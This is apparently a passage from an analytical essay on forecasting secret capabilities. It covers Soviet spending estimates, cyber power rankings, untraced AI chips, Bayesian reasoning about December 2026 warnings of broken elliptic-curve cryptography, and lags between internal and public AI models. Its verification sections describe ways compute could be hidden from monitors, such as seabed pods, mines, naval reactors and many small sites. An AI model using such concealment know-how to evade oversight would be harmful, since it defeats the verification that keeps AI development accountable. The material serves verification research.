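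In 2016 another team completed the 768-bit calculation in about 5,000 core-years, a seventh of the estimate. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) then lowered the 1,024-bit estimate to about 6 million core-years and the hardware price to roughly $13 million, and warned that estimates from the formula are often wrong by a factor of ten. Even ten times that price, $130 million, would be little more than 1 per cent of the NSA's annual budget, so the conclusion that it could afford the attack is much more reliable than any of the price estimates.

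All these prices assume published methods. An agency with a better secret method would pay less, so these estimates are good evidence that an actor could have afforded a capability but much weaker evidence that it could not.

### What the Soviet Union spent

During the Cold War the CIA worked in the opposite direction, estimating Soviet military spending from the forces it could detect. The published Soviet defence budget was a single figure that few Western analysts believed. CIA analysts counted soldiers, tanks, ships and aircraft and multiplied each number by an estimated price. They used dollar prices to estimate what the same forces would cost the United States, and rouble prices to estimate the burden on the Soviet economy.

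In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it learned that Soviet weapons cost far more roubles than its analysts had assumed. The Soviet Union was spending about twice as much as they had thought to get much the same forces, so its arms industry was less efficient than it had seemed. Some people wrongly took the new figure to mean that the Soviet threat had doubled.

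Someone who obtained the true Soviet budget before 1976 and divided it by the CIA's prices at the time would have concluded that the Soviet Union had about twice as many weapons as it did. Analysts working in dollars also valued Soviet conscripts at American military pay, so a pay rise for American soldiers made the Soviet army look more expensive. Analysts were also slow to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, which the CIA did not report until 1983.

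### Rankings of national cyber power

The *National Cyber Power Index* is a well-known attempt to compare what states can do in cyberspace. Harvard University's Belfer Center published it in 2020 and updated it in 2022, and it ranks 30 countries. The first edition covered seven objectives, including defence, foreign intelligence and destroying an enemy's infrastructure. For each country, it scored capability from public data, such as high-tech exports and the size of military cyber units, and intent from sources such as national strategies and past attacks, then multiplied the two.

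Multiplying capability by intent is reasonable for measuring how much power a state tries to use, but it lowers the scores of secretive states. A state with a capability of 0.9 that says and does little in public might get 0.3 for intent and a total of 0.27, while a state with a capability of 0.5 and an intent of 0.8 gets 0.40. Israel finished outside the top ten in 2020, although it has long had a reputation as one of the most capable states.

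*Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, relied more on expert judgement. It assessed 15 countries in seven categories and sorted them into three tiers. The United States was alone in the first tier. Israel was in the second, with China, Russia, Britain and others, and North Korea and Iran were in the third.

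The IISS comes closer to measuring capability, because two of its categories are intelligence and offensive ability. But it had to judge those two from past operations, leaks and official statements, so it faced the same problems as any other outsider. The remaining categories, such as governance, security and global leadership, describe a country's effort and general strength. A country with a weak digital economy can still be dangerous if it has a few thousand skilled people. North Korea does badly on most of these remaining categories, but its hackers spread WannaCry around the world.

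Both assessments are useful for judging which states could afford a broad cyber programme, but not much help in deciding whether a state has a particular exploit. A forecaster who has already counted budgets and staff should not treat a high ranking as new evidence.

### The missing chips

AI depends on specialised chips, which are easier to count. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Analysts usually express computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip.

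The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by starting from chipmakers' revenue and dividing the chips among buyers using company statements, capital spending and analysts' estimates. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

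A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing, so the largest could have roughly a million at most. It would be that large only if one actor had every missing chip and put them all in one place. If ten actors had equal shares, none could have a cluster of more than 100,000 chips.

The ceiling is approximate, because the remainder is a small difference between large estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, which is as much as the unexplained remainder.

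Smuggling is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The world total probably already includes these chips under their original buyers, so adding them to the missing million could count them twice.

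Trade records can expose part of the flow of servers into China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese factories add much less uncertainty for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks fast memory.

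Secret government projects also need suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not how they are used, so an agency could run a secret project on chips that outsiders have already traced to a cloud company. The ceiling of a million applies only to hidden chips, and there is no similar ceiling on the secret use of known chips. Company reporting laws may fill some of this gap.

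### What gives a site away

Chips also need electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), as much as about 108,000 American homes use on average. Other estimates range from 100 to 160 MW, depending on how much cooling and networking they include. The table scales the 130 MW figure down to smaller sites, assuming the owner has not disguised them.

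| H100s at one site | Power | From a satellite | In electricity records | From suppliers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large building, substation and cooling equipment | Very large, steady load | Huge orders and many insiders |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers unusual for the building's size | Visible, but similar to some factories | Large orders, permits and company records |
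| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's | Stands out mainly by its steadiness | Fewer records and fewer insiders |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | Needs detailed meter data | Very little |

Searching for data centres by satellite requires no cooperation from anyone on the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Nobody had tried to hide these sites, so the result is a best case. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

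Researchers disagree about whether electricity records can reveal a hidden AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100 chips could not be picked out from millions of medium-sized businesses. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, because few businesses use power at a steady rate all day and night. In one sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts (kW), only 6 out of 796 were nearly as steady as an AI site. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings that use that much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. Parshall's case is stronger where the authorities have detailed meter data.

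Canadian experience suggests that electricity records can help find hidden sites. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s with cooling, which Parshall puts at 26 kW. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This comparison would not reveal an AI site that paid for its electricity, though, so the Canadian result applies only partly to AI.

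An operator could also hide chips at a site that already uses far more electricity than the chips need. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 chips each. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 130 of these sites. Inspectors choosing sites at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit a site that has them.

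Foreign observers usually can't get such records, and a government that is hiding a site can falsify them or avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of the larger reactors might power 100,000 H100s.

People who know about a hidden project may also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews because they need no new technology, but says that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of exposing a project, a secret shared by 1,000 people has an 86 per cent chance of coming out within two years, while one shared by 50 has about a 10 per cent chance. The chance per insider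 can be much lower under a strict security service, as it was in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Under water and underground

A state could try to hide its computers from satellites by putting them on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether this could work for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, each using 2 MW. Existing undersea cables can carry enough power, and seawater cools well.

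Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large cluster underwater. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. On land, technicians can fix many faults by cleaning or reconnecting a part. Underwater, with current designs, they would have to raise the whole pod. A state could install many spares instead, but that would be expensive and slow.

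Once the pods were running, outsiders would have trouble finding them. The heat would probably disperse before it warmed the surface noticeably, except in shallow, calm water. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, and the transformers' hum would be hard to distinguish from the noise of wind farms or ships. Construction would be much easier to spot, because observers can track the ships that lay the cables. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay the power cables needed. Regular maintenance would give observers more chances to notice the pods.

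Teague and colleagues think that a state would find it easier to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory than on the seabed. A mine would explain the digging, and a factory would explain the deliveries, workers and heavy use of power. Technicians could also reach the machines at either site. A forecaster who worries about concealed sites should therefore give more attention to mines and heavy industry than to the seabed.

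### From inputs to capability

Even a perfect count of hidden chips would not show what their owner could do with them. Converting chips to capability is the least reliable step in the estimate, and it is becoming less reliable.

The power needed to train a model of a given capability falls quickly as training methods and chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls about threefold a year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these gains would cut the power needed by a factor of about 23 over two years. A model that needs a 130 MW site today might then need only a 6 MW site, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. But the public frontier would also have advanced by then, so the hidden site would be reproducing a two-year-old capability. Power limits are therefore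 better evidence against a long hidden lead than against a dangerous hidden model.

An operator can also use distributed training, in which several sites each train their own copy of a model and periodically exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest that 20 sites of 5,000 chips could do the work of one site of 100,000, and that a state would probably accept an extra cost of 30 per cent. Each site would use about 6 MW.

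Splitting the work into much smaller pieces is harder, because every site must hold a full copy of the model in memory. Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 1,300 sites of 16 chips if memory were unlimited, and nearly 34,000 if each site stayed within the memory limit in one proposed treaty.

A state or company can rent chips abroad instead of buying them. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and notes that two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not own most of the computing power they use. A small stock of chips is therefore poor evidence of a weak AI programme. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, but none of the five is a government.

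Theft weakens the link between resources and capabilities the most. Someone who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it and needs only enough chips to run it, which is about eight for a model the size of GLM-5.2. A site that small would be too small to spot by satellite or for an electricity company to notice.

Comparing data centres can greatly overstate the gap between two countries' AI capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But the best Chinese open-weight model was only four or five months behind the best closed American models in hacking tests.

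A range is better than a single figure for estimating what a state can do with its chips. Suppose the evidence limits a state to 50,000 hidden H100s, and its methods could be anywhere from a third as efficient as public ones to three times as efficient. Its chips would then be equivalent to between about 17,000 and 150,000 H100s running public methods. If public methods improve threefold a year, the top of that range corresponds to methods a year ahead of public ones. Evidence about the quality of the state's researchers could narrow the range more than another satellite photograph would.

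## Combining the evidence into one probability

Base rates, leaks, budgets and public tools each provide partial evidence, and they often conflict. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine them into one probability. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to judge how much each clue is worth and whether two clues are really the same one.

The encryption warnings of December 2026 are a useful case because outsiders still don't know the truth. On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in a type of encryption now in use, but they didn't name the type. Within days, cryptographers had worked out which type it probably was, and some people suspected that the NSA had known about the weaknesses for a decade.

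### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the thing is true in one case for every four in which it is false. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the capability exists than if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that an agency can break a certain cipher, and the agency then stops using that cipher for its own secrets. If an agency that could break the cipher would do this 60 per cent of the time, and one that couldn't would do it 15 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives even odds, or a probability of 50 per cent.

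Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however alarming it is.

### What silence is worth

Often the evidence is that nothing has turned up. If a capability exists with probability *p*, and outsiders would have noticed it with probability *d*, the chance that it exists after they have noticed nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.3, then out of 100 suspected capabilities, 40 exist and outsiders notice 12 of them. Outsiders notice nothing in the other 88 cases, but the capability exists in 28 of those. Noticing nothing therefore lowers the estimate only from 40 to 32 per cent.

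Several years of silence are stronger evidence against a hidden capability than one year, but weaker than they seem. If the initial estimate that the capability exists is 40 per cent, and a real capability would have an independent 30 per cent chance of detection each year, five years of silence lower the estimate to 10 per cent. But some capabilities are much easier to notice than others. If half have a yearly detection probability of 50 per cent and half have one of 10 per cent, the average in the first year is still 30 per cent, but five years of silence lower the estimate only to 17 per cent. Most of the capabilities that are easy to notice have been detected by then, so another year of silence is weaker evidence than the first.

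The formula assumes that outsiders never raise a false alarm. If they would wrongly report a capability 10 per cent of the time when there is none, one silent year lowers the estimate from 40 per cent to 34 instead of 32. Silence can raise the estimate only if outsiders are more likely to report a capability when there is none than when there is one. Team B broke this rule in its assessment of Soviet submarine detection.

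### The NSA's change of course in 2015

The December case begins with elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key encryption that uses short keys. Its users agree on a curve, and two standard ones, P-256 and P-384, are named for their size in bits. Cryptographers also measure security in bits. A system with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break by the best known method, and each extra bit doubles the work. By public estimates, a good curve's security is half its size, so P-256 has 128 bits and P-384 has 192. RSA, the older public-key system, needs a 3,072-bit key for 128 bits of security, and a 2,048-bit key gives 112.

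The NSA promoted elliptic curves for two decades. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes a standards meeting in December 1995 where RSA supporters were attacking the new method. The NSA's representative left to make a phone call and returned to announce that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for the whole US government. In 2005 the NSA published Suite B, a list of recommended algorithms that included the curves P-256 and P-384 but left out RSA.

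In August 2015 the agency reversed itself. It cited progress in quantum computing, which could one day break both elliptic curves and RSA. It advised vendors who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare instead for post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers. It also removed P-256 from its approved list, kept P-384, and restored RSA with a minimum key of 3,072 bits.

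The cryptographers Koblitz and Menezes went through the possible reasons. They ruled out carelessness, because a committee discusses every sentence of such a statement. They doubted the NSA could break elliptic curves. People who had seen the files Edward Snowden leaked found no sign that the agency was ahead of outsiders in this area, and outsiders had made no significant progress against ordinary curves in 30 years. They also thought the NSA would not promote a system it knew to be weak, since Russian or Chinese mathematicians might find the same weakness and use it against Americans.

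They did leave open the possibility that the NSA knew a method that cut a curve's security from half its size in bits to a third. P-384 would then provide the 128 bits that everyone had expected from P-256, which would explain why only P-384 survived. They also gave a more ordinary explanation, that P-256 might fall to existing methods or small improvements within a few decades while P-384 would not. Matthew Green, in *A riddle wrapped in a curve* (2015), thought a secret advance against elliptic curves was the most intriguing hypothesis in the paper, though he saw no firm reason to believe it.

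### What officials and companies announced in December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published its papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. On the same day, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography.

Two days later the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it described discoveries by AI companies affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the agency did not identify the companies or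 the algorithms.

Some early coverage, including Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), wrongly connected the warning with the lattice papers. This was a natural guess because the two announcements came within two days of each other.

On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged a faster transition. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST named no algorithm and seems to have discussed only the published lattice work, not the private discoveries.

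Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the main point in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had reported their findings to the government, and the government was referring to these weaknesses on 2 December. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were unrelated to the lattice papers or NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement was partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

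On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI research into codebreaking. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in The Jerusalem Post, gives the account of Reuters's two unnamed sources. They said the proposals include security clearances for researchers and letting the NSA see any significant finding first. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, and that Anthropic's pause began in October.

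### How Valsorda worked out what was affected

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) on the day of the NSA's warning. His analysis focused on what the agency had left out.

The NSA had told operators to look for algorithms that it did not approve. Its examples included every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, and therefore P-256, though the NSA did not name it. They also included EdDSA, a signature system that usually runs on another 256-bit curve, and a family of specialised systems that mostly use curves of about the same size. The NSA did not include RSA in the examples, and in a footnote it allowed 2,048-bit RSA keys where older equipment needed them.

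This is the reverse of public estimates, which put P-256 as stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The method probably did not need a quantum computer, because a new quantum method would pose little threat without a big advance in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such advance.

There are objections to reading so much into a list. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken and had not approved any of them for these networks. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly argued that because the NSA dropped P-256 a decade ago, leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new break. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) offers an innocent reason for the RSA exception.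 Some old equipment may work only with 2,048-bit RSA, while the NSA may know of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384.

These objections explain why P-256 was on the list better than they explain why 2,048-bit RSA was left off. The NSA doesn't approve 2,048-bit RSA either, so a list that only copied old policy would probably have included it.

A forecaster can weigh the explanations by estimating how probable the NSA's advice would be under each. The figures below are illustrative. Each entry in the last column is the product of the two middle columns in that row, divided by the sum of those products, 0.215.

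| What the companies found a weakness in | Probability before the advice | Chance of advice like this | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit curves, but not RSA | 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| RSA, with or without the curves | 40 per cent | 5 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Something else | 30 per cent | 15 per cent | 21 per cent |

The advice raises the probability of the first explanation from 30 to 70 per cent. Even under that explanation the advice had only a 50 per cent chance of appearing, but it was much less likely under the others. Someone who considered only whether the advice fitted a weakness in elliptic curves could not tell how strong the evidence was. American analysts made that mistake with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

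### Clues that repeat each other

More evidence arrived over the next two days. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Garrett notes that Chrome will go on trusting these organisations' 2,048-bit RSA keys, which suggests somebody at Google thinks P-256 is now the weaker of the two. But Chrome will go on accepting P-256 keys from individual websites, so the attack probably takes considerable resources. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack beats its expected level of security.

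Suppose each of these clues has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds after the NSA's advice, about 2.3 to 1, by 3 and by 3 again gives 21 to 1, or 95 per cent. This is correct only if the clues are independent. The proper rule for two clues is

joint ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B, given A

If B merely repeats A, its ratio given A is 1. Google is a leading AI company, so Chrome's engineers may have had inside information, but they may also have been following the NSA's published advice. Schneier's source may have known the secret, or may have heard a confident version of Valsorda's reasoning. If these possibilities reduce the ratios to 2 and 1.5, the probability is 87 per cent.

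Support that repeats evidence already counted should add almost nothing to the probability. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), computer scientist Steve Bellovin also thinks that some elliptic curves are in trouble and RSA is not, but he relies on Valsorda's analysis. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit curve, fell in price, but that isn't separate evidence either, because traders were reading the same announcements.

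Even statements from people with inside knowledge can be hard to interpret. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. It would be odd to retreat if he knew that RSA was in danger, or to give the original advice if he knew it was safe. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so the people who talk most freely may be the ones who know least.

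The rumours may also draw on old speculation. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumour that a curve's security in bits has dropped from half its size to a third, which would leave P-256 with 85 bits. Cook estimates that breaking one key would cost very roughly $100 million. The rumour matches a possibility that Koblitz and Menezes raised in 2015. It would be strong evidence for that possibility if its source knew of an actual result, but not if the source was only repeating their paper.

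### Clues that somebody planted

An owner who knows that outsiders are watching can plant evidence. A forecaster allows for this by raising the probability of the evidence under the explanation that the owner wants to hide.

The NSA, which wrote the advice that Valsorda analysed, has misled encryption users before. Koblitz and Menezes recount how the Snowden files exposed a back door that the agency had put in a standard random-number generator. Reuters then reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make that generator the default in one of its products. Koblitz and Menezes also discuss theories that the NSA's 2015 announcement was meant to deceive. One is that the agency could break RSA encryption and wanted the public to keep using it. Another is that it wanted to frighten Russia and China into wasting huge sums on quantum computers.

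Suppose there were a one-in-five chance that the NSA would deliberately leave RSA off its list to hide a weakness the AI companies had found in it. In the table, the probability of seeing the advice if RSA is weak would rise from 5 to 24 per cent. The probability that the weakness is in 256-bit curves and not RSA would fall from 70 to 52 per cent.

One in five is much too high a chance that the advice is a trick. The NSA addressed it to the operators of American classified networks, so a trick would endanger the secrets it was supposed to protect. The NSA also recommended RSA only as a stopgap on the way to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned, which would be an expensive way to support someone else's deception. With a one-in-fifty chance of a trick, the probability is 67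 per cent, hardly different from 70.

### Confirmed, inferred and rumoured

By 7 December, when Soghoian last updated his account, neither the government nor the companies had named the affected systems. The main claims at that point were as follows.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Confirmed | US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI |
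| The weaknesses are separate from the lattice papers | Confirmed | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| AI companies paused codebreaking research at the NSA's request | Reported | Unnamed sources |
| 256-bit curves are affected and RSA is not | Inferred | The NSA's list and Chrome's plans |
| P-256 has about 85 bits of security left | Rumoured | No named source |
| The NSA has known since 2015 | Inferred, from weaker clues | The NSA's past decisions |

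The last claim needs its own estimate. The companies' discoveries show that a weakness exists, but not who found it first. The NSA's warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this claim, because the agency would have had good reason to issue it whether it had known for ten years or ten weeks.

### The case that the NSA already knew

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the agency has long had an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves. On this view it spoke up only because AI models could now find the same thing, so that keeping the secret had become more dangerous than useful. Wang relies on four clues:

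- In 2015 the NSA required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. If it simply wanted a higher standard, it should have raised both.
- It discouraged vendors from moving to elliptic curves. The stated reason was quantum computing, but RSA is vulnerable to that too, and no quantum computer of 2015 came close to threatening either.
- It later opposed hybrid schemes, in which an attacker has to break both an elliptic curve and a post-quantum method. A hybrid is a cheap form of insurance, unless one already knows that the curve adds little.
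- In December 2026 it still accepted P-384. Attacks tend to improve, so an agency that had heard of this one a few weeks earlier could hardly be confident that larger curves would hold.

Each has innocent explanations. Suite B had two levels, apparently with P-256 for Secret information and P-384 for Top Secret, while the list that replaced it in 2015 had one level for everything up to Top Secret. Merging the levels would have removed P-256 automatically. Bellovin also points out that some government information must stay secret for 75 years or more, which is a good reason to want a wide security margin. Neither point explains why the NSA still allowed RSA at 128 bits of security. The NSA said that old systems would stay in use much longer than it had planned, so it may have made an exception for them.

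An NSA official told one vendor that the advice about spending was for government agencies with small security budgets, which could not afford to upgrade twice. Koblitz and Menezes were not convinced, because the agency had addressed the general public. They also report that the NSA published the statement without consulting NIST, and that it surprised even the NSA's own defensive researchers. They took this as a sign that the motive was political, and that perhaps the agency wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Snowden scandal. But a secret discovery by the agency's codebreakers might have surprised the same people, so their surprise doesn't favour either explanation.

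The NSA said it objected to hybrids because they were complicated and less efficient. In December 2026 it accepted a hybrid that uses a 256-bit curve, because that was the most widely available way to get post-quantum protection quickly. Valsorda thinks this makes the original explanation more believable.

The NSA may have had longer than a few weeks to study the problem before it recommended P-384. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses "in recent months", and the report that Anthropic paused its research in October suggests that the NSA knew something by then. The agency also wouldn't need much confidence in P-384 to recommend it as a stopgap. Valsorda recommends it too, while making plans in case it fails.

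The four clues are therefore real but not strong evidence. There is some historical reason to take unexplained NSA decisions seriously. For example, the agency's change to SHA-0 fixed a real flaw. But people suspected P-256 for years because the NSA never explained the "seed" numbers it used to generate the curve. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that the seeds had come from timestamps.

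### Multiplying the clues

The question first needs a threshold and a date. In August 2015, did the NSA know a way to break a 256-bit curve in fewer than 2¹¹² steps, the public estimate for breaking 2,048-bit RSA? We assume for now that the AI companies did find a weakness of that size.

A "yes" would mean a lead of about eleven years. The record of codebreaking suggested a one-in-six chance of a lead much longer than five years in a heavily studied field, so 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, is a reasonable starting probability for a lead of eleven. This already accounts for no outsider publishing the weakness in all that time, so counting that again as evidence against Wang would be a mistake.

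The absence of any leak is a separate clue. The Snowden files date from 2013 or earlier and, as Green warned, might not mention a breakthrough even if there was one. If the method exists and had a 30 per cent chance of being leaked by now, the absence of a leak has a likelihood ratio of 0.7.

| Clue | Ratio if independent | Ratio given the clues above |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping P-256 while accepting 3,072-bit RSA | 3 | 3 |
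| Discouraging the move to elliptic curves | 2 | 1.2 |
| Opposing hybrids | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Still accepting P-384 in 2026 | 2 | 1.3 |
| No sign of the method in any leak | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **All clues multiplied** | **12.6** | **3.6** |
| **Probability, starting from 10 per cent** | **58 per cent** | **29 per cent** |

Treating the clues as independent makes Wang's theory more likely than not. But the first two come from the same announcement, and one innocent cause could have produced both. If the NSA had decided in 2015 that elliptic curves had no long-term future, it would have trimmed the list and told vendors to save their money. It would also have seen little point in hybrids that still used the curves. The fourth clue partly repeats the first, since in 2026 the agency was pointing people to the list it had made in 2015. Given the first clue, the other three together multiply the odds by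 only 1.7, instead of 6.

Both figures still assume that the weakness is in 256-bit curves. Multiplying 29 per cent by the 87 per cent chance of that gives about 25 per cent. Treating every clue as independent throughout would instead mean multiplying 58 per cent by 95 per cent, which gives about 55 per cent. Wang's claim that the attack was practical deserves a lower probability than either, because an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps would count as a "yes" here but require far more computation than anyone could carry out.

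The 25 per cent figure is only approximate. Before the allowance for which system is weak, starting from 5 per cent instead of 10 would give 16 per cent, and starting from one in six would give 42 per cent. Halving or doubling the ratio for the first clue has much the same effect. A forecaster could fairly report "about one in four, and probably between one in eight and two in five".

Publishing the weakness would provide a better test than further study of the NSA's wording. If the weakness leaves P-384 with almost exactly 128 bits of security, the 2015 choice will look much more deliberate, and a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 29 to 55 per cent. If the method depends on mathematics that nobody had developed by 2015, or works nearly as well against P-384, a ratio of one-third would instead lower the probability to 12 per cent.

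## Monitoring AI capabilities that are unreleased or used in secret

Outsiders who want to know how good the most advanced AI is have to consider that a company's best internal model may be better than anything it sells, and that a state may be using AI for spying or sabotage without anyone noticing. The gap between internal and released models is easier to measure than secret state use, because companies eventually release many of their models and sometimes say when their own staff began using them.

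### From first internal use to release

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, when it gave selected organisations access. By 9 June the public could use a successor, Claude Fable 5, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Staff therefore had access six weeks before the selected organisations and 15 weeks before the public could use the successor.

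The gap lasted longer for hacking. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. The public could not freely run a model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer attack tests until November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A rival's release can also shorten a company's lead over the public frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and completed AISI's 32-step attack half as often. A company's unreleased models can be months ahead of its own products but only weeks ahead of the public frontier, so forecasters have to specify which gap they mean.

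An older case gives a wider range. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and another in October. The gap between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine if he meant the second. Staff still have to test a newly trained model before relying on it, so the period of useful internal access was probably shorter.

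### Results from models that nobody else can use

A company can also reveal an unreleased model by publishing its output. Mathematical proofs suit this well, because outsiders can check a proof but learn little from it about how to build the model. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The company said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that reached the same standard on the same problems, which suggests a lead of about four months.

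But two researchers, Huang and Yang, had needed only days to get a similar result from a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the model repeatedly check and correct its proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. The same model had earned less than a third of the marks in an independent test that used simpler methods. Some of OpenAI's apparent lead may therefore have come from how it used its model.

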